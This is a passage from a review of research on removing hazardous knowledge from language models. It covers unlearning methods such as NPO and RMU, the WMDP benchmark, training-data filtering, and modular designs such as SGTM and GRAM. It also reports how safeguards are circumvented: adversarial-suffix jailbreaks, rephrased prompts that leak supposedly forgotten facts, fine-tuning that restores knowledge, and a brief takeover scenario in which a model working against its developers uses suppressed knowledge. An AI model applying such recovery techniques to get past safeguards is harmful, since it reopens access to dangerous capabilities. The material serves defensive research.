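By the fourth update, NPO has almost stopped changing the model, while gradient ascent has destroyed the vaccine answer. NPO has still badly damaged that answer, because its loss doesn't account for the fact that *a* matters for vaccines. NPO limits the damage, but the developer still needs a retain term to repair it.

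Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this for simple classifiers whose forget examples have little in common. The distance between the weights and their starting point grows in proportion to the number of updates under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. The weights keep moving under NPO, but a developer has much more time to stop the procedure before the model breaks.

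Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark built from 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. They taught Llama 2 7B about all the authors, then tried to make it forget some of them. They also trained a model on only the remaining authors and used a statistical test to check whether the unlearned model behaved like this one, which had never seen the material to be forgotten. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method that passed this test while largely preserving the model's other abilities. When the task was to forget only 1%, gradient ascent did best at its sixth update and then deteriorated rapidly. A developer could in principle stop at the best update, but the researchers found no pattern that would predict which one it is.

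Raising the weight of the retain term from 0 to 2 also improved forgetting, which surprised the researchers, but raising it further to 5 made forgetting worse. They suspect that the retain term preserves the form of a normal answer, so NPO only has to change the facts in it. With suitable weights, the method could make the model forget 90% of the authors.

Facts about invented authors are unusually easy to separate because one fictional novelist's birthplace has no bearing on another's. Knowledge about making a virus spread is harder to separate because much of it is also useful for stopping the virus.

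### WMDP and representation misdirection

Li and colleagues needed questions about dangerous knowledge to test unlearning, but publishing real weapons questions would have helped attackers. The WMDP benchmark therefore asks about precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge. Research on making existing pathogens more transmissible, for instance, is a precursor to developing new ones. Specialists wrote 3,668 questions (1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry) at a cost of more than $200,000. They started from the steps an attacker would have to take, such as gathering information about a target, finding a flaw, breaking in and keeping control. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

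Each question has four possible answers, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that the model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. They do not treat a high score as proof of danger, because the model may still be unable to plan an attack.

They had also set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and used them to check whether the proxy works. Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, scored about the same on these questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. The unlearning therefore seems to have carried over from the milder material to the more dangerous material, at least for this model on multiple-choice questions.

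The paper's unlearning method is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. Whereas gradient ascent and NPO work on the probabilities of the model's answers, RMU works on the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes a text. RMU is meant to scramble these numbers when the text is hazardous and leave them unchanged otherwise.

The developer first chooses a layer and keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. A program then draws a random direction u, a list of numbers with a total length of 1, which stays the same throughout. For each token t in the forget texts, RMU compares the model's activations at that layer with a distant point in that direction:

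L_forget = average of ‖M_updated(t) − c · u‖²

M_updated(t) is the list of activations in the model undergoing unlearning. c is a number that sets how far away the target is, and ‖·‖² means squaring every difference between the two lists and adding up the results. For tokens in the retain texts, the target is the frozen model's own activations, M_frozen(t):

L_retain = average of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

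The full loss is L_forget + α · L_retain. RMU reduces it by adjusting only the weights in the chosen layer and the two layers before it.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 6.5, the value Li and colleagues used for Zephyr. The target is then (3.9, 5.2). If the activations on a hazardous token are (1, 2), the forget loss is 2.9² + 3.2², or about 18.7, and training reduces it by moving them towards the target. If one activation on a harmless token drifts by 0.1, the retain loss is only 0.01. But the retain loss is multiplied by α, which was 1,200 for Zephyr, so this drift adds 12 to the total loss, and training therefore keeps activations on harmless text almost unchanged while moving those on hazardous text a long way.

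A random direction works because the effect depends on the size of the activations. An earlier version of the method pushed activations towards those of a novice in the subject, but Li and colleagues found that the direction made no difference. When activations are unusually large in an early layer, the later layers have difficulty processing them.

The researchers did not train on the WMDP questions themselves. They used biology papers and passages about hacking as the forget set and Wikipedia articles as the retain set. They left chemistry out because they were less sure that the safety benefit would justify the loss of general ability. These were the results for three open-weight models, in per cent:

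| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Scores on hazardous questions fell close to chance, while general knowledge scores fell by two points or less, although the loss was much greater in the benign subjects closest to the forget set. Scores on a test of conversation barely changed. Li and colleagues also adapted Yao and colleagues' method, which had worked on harmful answers to questions but transferred badly to a whole field of science. On Zephyr, it lowered the biology score only to 59.5% and cut the general knowledge score to 44.7%.

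RMU is still a standard baseline. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that two small models scored lower on WMDP and slightly higher on general knowledge after its method, UUE, than after RMU. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, object that RMU's developers found the right layer by trial and error. Their method first looks for the layers that store knowledge. They corrupt a question so that the model gets it wrong, then restore the activations in one place at a time to see which restoration brings back the right answer.

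KUDA also removes most of the part of each update that would disturb the retain set. If it removed all of that part, an update to the three-weight model would subtract some amount from b and half that amount from a, and add that half to c. The sum a + c would stay the same, so the vaccine answer would keep its probability of 0.88 while the forget answer became less likely. On WMDP, Fang and colleagues report that KUDA removed nearly all the target knowledge and reduced general performance by 1.7%.

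### Where suppression is enough

Yao and colleagues want a model to stop giving harmful answers, and suppressing the knowledge behind those answers can achieve that. One variant of their method replaces the harmful answer with a fixed refusal, so it is hard to distinguish from refusal training. Their argument about cost holds whether or not the model still has the knowledge.

Jailbreaks are a harder test, because suppression fails if any message brings the knowledge out. Li and colleagues tried an automated attack that adds a string of odd characters to a question and adjusts the string until the model starts to answer. The attack worked on the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps. After RMU, the model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours. This is encouraging, but they tried only one biology question and one cybersecurity question.

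They also trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the model's activations, and these did only slightly better than chance. This makes it less likely that RMU merely prevents the model from outputting information it still contains, but the information could remain in a form that simple classifiers can't detect.

The argument holds against attackers who have the weights only if unlearning actually removes the knowledge. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU changes only three layers and may hide knowledge more than remove it. When they trained an unlearned model further on the cybersecurity texts, its score recovered. They therefore recommend RMU mainly for models that stay on the developer's servers. For open-weight models, they claim only that RMU makes misuse harder for people who use the model without modifying it.

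Roger's argument about AI takeover also requires removing knowledge rather than suppressing it. A model working against its developers might use suppressed knowledge without anyone jailbreaking it. Roger and Deeb found that the methods they tested, including RMU, were much closer to refusal training than to removing information. In his essay, Roger therefore argues for developing a technology that removes knowledge, and he does not claim that developers already have it.

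## The case for keeping dangerous knowledge out or in a separable part

Roger hopes for a method that removes knowledge from a trained model. A developer can also act earlier and filter dangerous material out of the training data. Or the developer can let the model learn the material, but steer training so that the knowledge collects in a small set of weights that can be deleted later.

The argument for keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model, or in a part that can be removed, is that unlearning comes too late. By the end of training, the same weights store dangerous knowledge and ordinary biology, and adjusting them may only hide the dangerous knowledge, which an attacker can then uncover. If the model never learned it, there is nothing to uncover, and deleting a part that holds all of it should have the same result.

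### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested keeping dangerous knowledge out by training language models from scratch with and without text related to biological weapons. To check hundreds of millions of documents with little compute, they used a language model to list the key terms in the 24,453 documents of WMDP's biology forget set, then searched the training data for those terms. About 8.4% of the training documents contained at least two of them.

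The "strong" filter removed every flagged document. The "weak" filter did the same for most of training, but in the final stage it kept flagged documents that a classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, classified as harmless. This reduced the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. The classifier is useful because a term like "pathogen" also appears in harmless text, such as advice to cover your cough. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

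Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The unfiltered model scored about 50% on WMDP's biology questions, so there was a moderate amount of knowledge for filtering to keep out. The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions that are hard to guess by shortcuts, and in a "cloze" format, which doesn't present the possible answers side by side. The filtered models scored at chance on the cloze questions. On multiple choice they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with Circuit Breakers, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's activations when it processes the unwanted subject. The researchers found no loss of ability outside biology.

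Removing a whole document also discards any harmless text in it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while keeping biology. In one version, the model could read medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In another, they replaced those tokens with a placeholder. At the largest size, 1.8 billion weights, a model trained on unfiltered data needed only about 1/7,000 of the training computation to predict medical text as well as the placeholder version. It needed about 1/30 of the computation to match a model trained with whole documents removed. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew.

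A model with no knowledge of a subject might also fail to recognise questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions. The placeholder version refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

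### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

A filter has to find nearly all of the dangerous text, because the model learns from any document the filter misses. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes selective gradient masking (SGTM), a method meant to make such misses less harmful. It came out of work at Anthropic and its fellowship programme.

Before training, the developer reserves a few weights in each layer for the dangerous subject. On text labelled as dangerous, the model uses all its weights to predict the next word, but only the reserved ones change, because the training procedure sets the gradients for the others to zero. On text labelled as safe, the procedure switches off the reserved weights, so the others learn to work without them. Unlabelled text updates all the weights as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

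The three-weight model illustrates the effect. As before, the forget answer has probability σ(a + b) and the vaccine answer σ(a + c), where *a* is the general knowledge of the virus that both need. Suppose all three weights start at 0, so both probabilities are 0.5, and training on the forget question can change only *b*. Training on the vaccine question first raises *a* and *c* together to 1, which brings the probability of the vaccine answer to 0.88. Training on the forget question then raises *b* to 1, and the forget answer reaches 0.88 too.

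Deleting *b* lowers the forget answer to σ(1), or 0.73, and leaves the vaccine answer at 0.88. A model trained only on the vaccine question would give the same probabilities, so in this case masking matches filtering. But 0.73 is still well above 0.5, because general knowledge of the virus helps with both questions and neither method can remove it.

To test the effect of missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text had no label, the model saw about 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the reserved weights were deleted, it knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from fewer than a million tokens. Once the reserved weights had begun to specialise in Spanish, the unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed those weights too. Leakage into the remaining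 weights shrank as models grew, though the largest had only 64 million weights.

They then removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They compared SGTM with a filter that removed biology articles and a stricter one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general ability, SGTM left the model worse at biology than either filter did. SGTM needed 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

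### Modules that a developer can delete

SGTM separates one subject from everything else. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once with GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a method developed at the company AE Studio with Anthropic.

The developer first adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer for each dual-use category. In the main test, the categories were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, which stood in for specialised software. Each module was a tenth as wide as the main part of the layer.

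When the model trains on virology text, it predicts with both its general weights and the virology module, and the module learns from the result. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as temporarily frozen during this step, but in the main test they were frozen only about half the time. Freezing them more often isolates the knowledge better but makes the model less competent in virology when the module is in place.

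Training on ordinary text always updates the general weights. For about a fifth of the batches of ordinary text, the procedure also switches on a randomly chosen module, so that the model learns to work with or without it. After training, the developer can keep or delete each module. With four categories, one training run can produce 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model, so a vetted biosecurity laboratory could have the virology module while the public version lacks it.

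Roland and colleagues measured the results with a "compute ratio":

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to match this model ÷ its full training

A ratio of 1 means that a model predicts text on a subject as well as an ordinary model does when fully trained, and 0.5 means that it predicts as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. The ratio should be close to 1 for subjects the developer keeps and as low as possible for the others.

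In the first test, the developers trained a model with 26 million weights on children's stories sorted by topic. Stories about alien encounters had a ratio of 0.99 when their module was in place. When the developers deleted the module for stories about deadlines, the ratio for that topic was 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never trained on those stories. Much of what a small model learns from stories on any topic is ordinary English, so even complete removal would not bring the ratio near zero.

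The main test used models with 800 million weights, trained on about 16 billion tokens of general text and roughly 40 million tokens from each dual-use category. GRAM came close to the performance of five separately filtered models with a fifth of the training computation. Training small add-ons to a filtered model, a technique called LoRA, worked about as well, but performance fell when the researchers switched on several add-ons together, which did not happen with GRAM's modules. GRAM also worked better when half the data had no labels, with an average ratio of 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA.

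The researchers repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM stayed close to filtering throughout, and the gap between kept and removed subjects widened as the models grew. But the ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size. Larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues acknowledge, and absolute ability is what matters to someone seeking help with a weapon.

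Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. Nobody yet knows how well the separation would last through the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. The tests measured how well models predict text, not whether they could help with a real task.

### How they compare with unlearning

All four studies also trained their models further on the missing subject and compared them with models treated only after training. MaxEnt, the unlearning method in the last row, makes a model as uncertain as possible about the forget set.

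| Study | Subject | Filtering or separation | Treatment after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biological weapons | Filtering resisted up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens | Circuit Breakers resisted less than a tenth as much |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, and placeholders 13 times as many | RMU took the fewest tokens to undo |
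| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | SGTM and the strict filter took 92 million tokens to undo, and the weaker filter 85 million | RMU took 13 million |
| Roland and colleagues | Four dual-use categories | GRAM and filtering largely resisted about 0.5 million tokens | The same training mostly reversed MaxEnt |

Acting early did better in every comparison, but the size of the advantage varied widely. Document filtering was more than ten times as durable as the alternative in one study and only 1.5 times as durable in another. The studies used different subjects, model sizes and unlearning methods, so it is hard to tell why. The attack on GRAM was also very small. O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as much text in theirs, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover some of the knowledge even from a filtered model.

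Filtering has a clearer advantage when nobody is attacking the model. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, much as a company might adapt a model for its own product. This quickly undid Circuit Breakers, but the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change.

Even 10,000 steps of further training may be a low barrier to a determined attacker. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models would cost about $50 in computing time. In their study, they filtered viral proteins out of the training data for models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The filtering damaged the models' predictions about viral proteins but largely spared their other predictions, and it worked better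 on larger models. But further training on the missing sequences restored the lost ability for less than $80, even in the largest model, with 3 billion weights. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps of training can probably run thousands, but argue that finding good text to train on is harder. WMDP was already expensive to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. This argument is reasonable for know-how that few people have written down, but weak for viral proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases. If the knowledge was never in the model, an attacker has to teach it, so the protection depends on how hard the material is to get.

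Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model, or in a separable part, may be worth doing for open-weight models, where any protection has to be in the weights. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic named modular training as a possible way to make them safer.

### One fixed model, and models that already exist

Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A developer who wants a second version for vaccine researchers has to train it separately, which is extremely expensive for the largest models. SGTM and GRAM avoid this because a single training run produces versions with and without the knowledge. But a developer has to choose one of these methods before training starts, so none of them can help with a model already in use.

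Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) offer a partial answer in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. Their method, REX, works on trained mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. REX adds eight experts to each layer, copied from the existing experts used more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. During further training, hazardous text changes only the new experts and ordinary text only the original ones, while the router learns to send hazardous text to the new ones. The developer deletes the new experts after this training.

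Deleting the new experts from Qwen3.5, a Chinese open-weight model, lowered its score on WMDP's biology questions from 83.2% to 62.9%. Most of the knowledge was therefore still elsewhere in the model. A light round of RMU brought the score down to 32.4%. General knowledge, measured by MMLU, fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, with much of the loss in biology and health.

The researchers then trained the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, leaving out the life sciences. The score of a version treated only with RMU rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, while the REX version's score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. But for REX, they put the hazardous experts back before this training and deleted them again afterwards, so that the deletion would remove most of the returning knowledge. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts. When the researchers trained the model without them,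 its score rose to 63.0%, recovering about 60% of what REX had removed. REX is therefore more useful to a developer preparing a new release than as protection for weights that other people will train, and it can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

### What the model can still read or work out

As with unlearning, the model can still use dangerous material that a user pastes into the prompt or a search tool finds. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers in the WMDP forget set, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Adding Circuit Breakers to a filtered model largely prevented this, which is a reason to combine filtering before training with treatment afterward. No combination they tried withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text. Shilov and colleagues expect that a model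 trained with SGTM could also use dangerous material supplied in the prompt.

A reader of the GRAM announcement by Roland and colleagues asked whether the method would remain useful once models could work out missing knowledge or keep learning after release. Someone argued in reply that it would, because a developer could still monitor what a model reads, and because a model that must first learn a whole field needs more computation. Such monitoring is possible only for models that run on the developer's servers.

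Other knowledge may be impossible to separate cleanly. Roland and colleagues accept that no method may work where dangerous abilities overlap heavily with ones people want. O'Brien and colleagues list a sample WMDP question about which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. A student of gene therapy would also need to know the answer.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing facts than for removing tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. They suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive. If so, a developer who wants a less toxic model still has reason to consider unlearning.

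### Labelling before training

Like unlearning, all of these methods require someone to decide which material is dangerous. Filtering, SGTM and GRAM require that decision before training and apply it to far more text. An unlearning team can work with a few thousand documents, but a filter has to sort the whole training set.

O'Brien and colleagues took their list of terms from the WMDP forget set, so their filter started from the WMDP creators' view of which biology is dangerous. Shilov and colleagues report that the filter caught 98% of the hazardous material, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier could make an effective filter if they set it to remove more text, given enough training. However, the model then loses more harmless material.

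Mistakes are also harder to correct than with unlearning. A team that removes too much through unlearning can go back to the original weights, but a developer whose filter was too broad has no earlier version of the model that contains the missing knowledge. With GRAM, the developer can restore a deleted module, but there is no module to delete for a danger that nobody had thought of when training began.

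GRAM and SGTM tolerate missing labels, but the strongest evidence for this comes from tests in which researchers removed labels at random. Real classifiers tend to miss the same kinds of text, such as dangerous advice in unfamiliar wording. Roland and colleagues say they have not yet studied such non-random errors.

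## The case against relying on unlearning, and whether the knowledge is gone or hidden

In all four comparisons of early and late action, further training restored unlearned knowledge faster than it taught a model something it had never learned. Some critics argue that no unlearning method, however good, could make a model safe. Others have looked for hidden knowledge in models that seem to have forgotten it.

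### What a perfect method would still leave

Bogen and colleagues, computer scientists and legal scholars, argue that unlearning cannot serve as a general solution for safety. They quote an interim report prepared for the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, which states that unlearning can help remove capabilities useful for making explosives and biological and chemical weapons, and for carrying out cyberattacks. In response, they identify five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what its methods do.

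Suppressing an answer does not remove the knowledge behind it. Suppose a developer trains a model on a paper about designing new viruses and later teaches it not to describe the paper's method. The method may still be in the weights, where it can affect other answers or be drawn out by unusual questions. Suppression might satisfy a rule about what users see, but it would probably not satisfy a law that required the developer to remove the paper itself.

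Removing information from the training data does not guarantee that a model can't produce it. Bogen and colleagues point out that someone could derive formulas for toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry course. If a developer deleted only the documents containing those formulas, the model might still derive them, but deleting high-school chemistry as well would remove far too much. They accept that a few items, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, may be dangerous enough on their own to remove, but most hazardous knowledge has no such clear boundary.

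A user can also supply the removed knowledge in the prompt. If someone pastes in a passage about a pathogen, the model can reason about it much as it would have before unlearning. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". Even exact unlearning does not prevent it, because the model can still read and reason. Benchmarks such as WMDP do not detect the problem because their multiple-choice questions neither supply the missing material nor ask for open-ended help with it.

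Controlling a model also doesn't control what people do with its answers. A user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule might ask only about an unclear step, or about a single missing detail of an ordinary chemical reaction. The same answer could be harmless to everyone else who asks.

The remaining mismatch concerns side effects, since removing some facts can change how a model answers questions about others that seem unrelated. The forum post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes a case in which unlearning also made the model far less likely to refuse requests. A developer who checked only the hazardous-knowledge score would miss this change.

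Some of these objections count more against unlearning than others. People can also misuse harmless answers from a search engine or a textbook, so that problem is no reason to prefer another safeguard. Pasted material is a more specific problem for unlearning, because changing the weights cannot control what a user supplies, while a classifier can examine the prompt and block it. But a classifier has to recognise what it blocks, so some knowledge of the subject remains in the system even if the main model has lost it.

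Bogen and colleagues do not expect the technical methods to improve much soon. They advise policymakers to expect imperfect results and to decide what counts as a reasonable best effort in each area of law. For example, if a company had removed specified data and suppressed related answers, a regulator might consider whether those steps were reasonable rather than seek a huge fine because the model still produced something similar. Bogen and colleagues also warn against expecting a model that can do "everything but X", because the ability to generalise that makes a model useful also lets it arrive at X in other ways.

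That advice fits privacy and copyright better than weapons. When a model reveals someone's address, a court can order compensation and the company can correct the fault. With a biological weapon, a single failure could be catastrophic however hard the developer had tried to prevent it. A best-efforts standard may still be a fair way to decide on penalties, but a developer cannot use it to judge whether a model is safe to release.

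### Rebuilding what the model lost

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that even if a developer removes a chemical synthesis route or a hacking technique, the model may reconstruct it by combining harmless knowledge that it kept. The developer could remove the harmless knowledge as well, but chemists and programmers need it. After losing one way to make a harmful substance, the model might also propose another that starts from different materials.

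Barez and colleagues therefore think unlearning works best for privacy, where a developer can identify the data to remove. They are more doubtful about using it to control what a model can do. They raise a similar objection to using it to prevent jailbreaks, because ways around a safeguard can arise from functions the model needs for ordinary use. They also doubt that it can reliably correct a model's values, which they think emerge from its wider knowledge and abilities.

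The claim about reconstruction has some experimental support. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) reports experiments on large encyclopaedic datasets in which related facts the model still held could be used to infer a fact that seemed to have been erased. Even facts the model held with low confidence could substantially weaken the unlearning. Testing each erased fact separately can therefore overstate how well the unlearning worked.

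Weak clues can add up. Suppose a model has five independent ways to work out a missing fact, each with a 0.2 probability of giving the right answer. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. The model would still have to tell the right answer from the wrong ones, and in chemistry that might take an experiment.

How much this matters depends on the knowledge removed. Encyclopaedic facts overlap heavily, so a model can often infer a missing fact from related ones. The practical details of a laboratory procedure may be much harder to infer, especially if few people have written them down. Models that reason better will be able to recover more of these details, as Roger accepts in his argument for unlearning. The argument applies equally to data filtering and GRAM, since it does not depend on how the knowledge came to be missing.

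### Training on some facts to recover others

Reconstruction is a concern only if the model has lost the knowledge. Retraining an unlearned model on the missing facts cannot show whether it had lost them, because the retraining might teach them again.

Deeb and Roger found a way around this problem in 2024. They divided the facts a model was supposed to have lost into two groups, chosen so that nobody could guess the facts in one group from those in the other. Playing the attacker, they trained the model on one group and then tested it on the other. If the model could again answer questions about the second group, the information must have survived in its weights, because the training could not have taught it those answers.

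The model regained 88% of the accuracy it had before unlearning, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report that compares the experiment with newer work. This is a share of the original accuracy, so a model that had scored 60% would return to about 53%. Guessing accounts for some of this. On four-option questions, the same model would score 25% by chance, which is 42% of its original accuracy. Even so, the 88% recovery is strong evidence that the methods had not removed most of the information.

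The experiment's result is narrower than it may appear. The attacker could train the model and already had some of the facts, which is realistic for an open-weight model but not for someone typing questions into a website. The experiment covered only methods that existed by 2024. Its design also depends on independent facts, and hazardous science contains few of those. The test can prove that knowledge survived, but a failure to recover it might only mean that the attack was too weak.

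AE Studio also took its GRAM tests as a sign that unlearning only suppresses knowledge, because further training mostly reversed the unlearning but not the deletion of a module. AE Studio developed GRAM, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

### Twenty-three models that seemed to have forgotten

These experiments changed the model and then checked how it answered. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, instead examined the internals of publicly available models. Other researchers had modified these models to forget the cybersecurity knowledge in WMDP.

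The researchers first changed how they scored the test. Normally, the model sees four answers labelled A to D and chooses a letter. They instead removed the letters and compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each answer. As 新智元 reports, some models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when they had to choose a letter. But without the letters, 14 of the 23 models still gave the highest probability to the right answer on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

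The researchers then examined individual neurons, the small units that make up much of a language model. A neuron responds to the text by producing a number, its activation, and adds

activation × v

to the model's internal state, where v is a fixed list of numbers belonging to that neuron. If the activation doubles, so does the neuron's contribution. An unlearning method can therefore change an answer by making a few neurons much more or less active, without touching whatever stores the fact.

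The tested models had about 460,000 neurons each. In several of them, returning a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. That would be hard to explain if unlearning had erased the answers, since a few dozen neurons are unlikely to hold a whole subject.

Shone and Dunlap found two main ways in which the knowledge stayed hidden. In one, some methods had trained the model so that cybersecurity text acted like a secret trigger and made its internal calculations go wrong. These methods looked the most successful on the ordinary test. With two of them, K-FADE and CUT, cybersecurity questions shifted the model's internal state in a consistent direction. When the researchers cancelled this shift, the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first rose from between 32% and 47% to between 72% and 84%.

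With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a simplified form of NPO) and TAR, the model instead seemed to arrive at the answer about halfway through its layers and then suppress it near the end. These methods had strengthened a group of neurons that were active on all kinds of text, typically by a factor of 3 to 50, but by several hundred with TAR. The layers before the suppression apparently still worked out the answer much as they had before unlearning.

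There are reasons for caution about the 14 models. Nine of the 23 did not meet the criterion. A model with no relevant knowledge would put the right answer first about a quarter of the time, and more often if the wording of the options gave it away, as it does in some WMDP questions. Recognising an answer among four is also much easier than producing it, let alone carrying out an attack. But odd wording cannot easily explain why cancelling one internal shift brought back so many answers. Together, the two kinds of evidence make a good case that many of these models kept the knowledge.

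A companion study of ordinary facts suggests why removing knowledge is so hard. 新智元 describes a neuron in a Llama model that pushed the model towards the word "John" both for questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. A developer who disabled that neuron to remove hacking knowledge could also damage the model's answers about the Bible. For 15 of the study's 18 facts, removing the fact meant disabling 44 to 273 neurons.

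In the companion study, researchers interfered with the neurons involved in recalling that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, and the model named Borges instead. A model that has lost a fact may therefore give a confident and plausible substitute. A wrong answer alone does not show whether the right one is missing or suppressed, and a developer who accidentally removes a safety fact may not notice that it is gone.

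### Asking the same question differently

Ordinary users cannot adjust a model's neurons, so it matters whether they can recover the knowledge by asking for it. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested this with researchers from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*. They taught Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about 3 billion weights, about all 200 invented authors in TOFU, a benchmark the developers of NPO had also used. They then tried six ways of making the model forget some of those authors.

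Two of the methods left the weights alone and added either a learned set of numbers, in place of a written instruction, or examples with deliberately wrong answers to the prompt. Both did poorly even under normal questioning once there was more to forget. Gupta and colleagues measured "forget quality", a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the model's behaviour on the forgotten authors matched that of a model that had never seen them. When the number of forgotten authors rose from two to twenty, the two methods' scores fell from 0.27 and 0.41 to less than 0.01. The researchers attacked only the other four methods, because models using these two had not appeared to forget.

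The test used 40 questions about two authors. The prompts came in eight styles, including role play, appeals to authority, multiple choice and plain rephrasing. Another language model wrote the prompts and revised them when they failed. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

| Method | Forget quality | Leaks, all styles | Leaks, plain rephrasing | Leaks, multiple choice |
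|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 77.5% | 47.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers | 0.919 | 75.3% | 80.0% | 45.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 82.5% | 70.0% |

Without unlearning, the leak rate was 87.5%. NPO, the most resistant method, therefore prevented only about one leak in six. SimNPO leaked on three-quarters of attempts despite an almost perfect forget-quality score. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), which presented the results in November, describes a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

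Plain rephrasing worked about as well as role play, so an attacker would not have needed much skill. Multiple-choice questions produced the fewest leaks with every method. Shone and Dunlap also found that asking a model to choose a letter can hide what it knows. If this is true more generally, WMDP scores will tend to overstate how well unlearning works, because WMDP consists entirely of multiple-choice questions.

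The leak rates are uncertain. A human checked ten of the responses and agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a plausible but wrong answer as a leak. Some questions may also be easy to guess. In the paper's main example, a model unlearned with SimNPO correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, an invented author, but a model that had never heard of him might well have guessed this from the name. We would need the leak rate of a model that never saw the two authors to know how much of the 72.8% comes from memory.

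Guessing probably does not explain most of the leaks, though. Easily guessed questions should leak under every method, but leakage scores for the same prompts were only weakly correlated across methods (−0.02 to 0.29). The judge's scores also agreed closely with a simple count of words shared with the correct answer.

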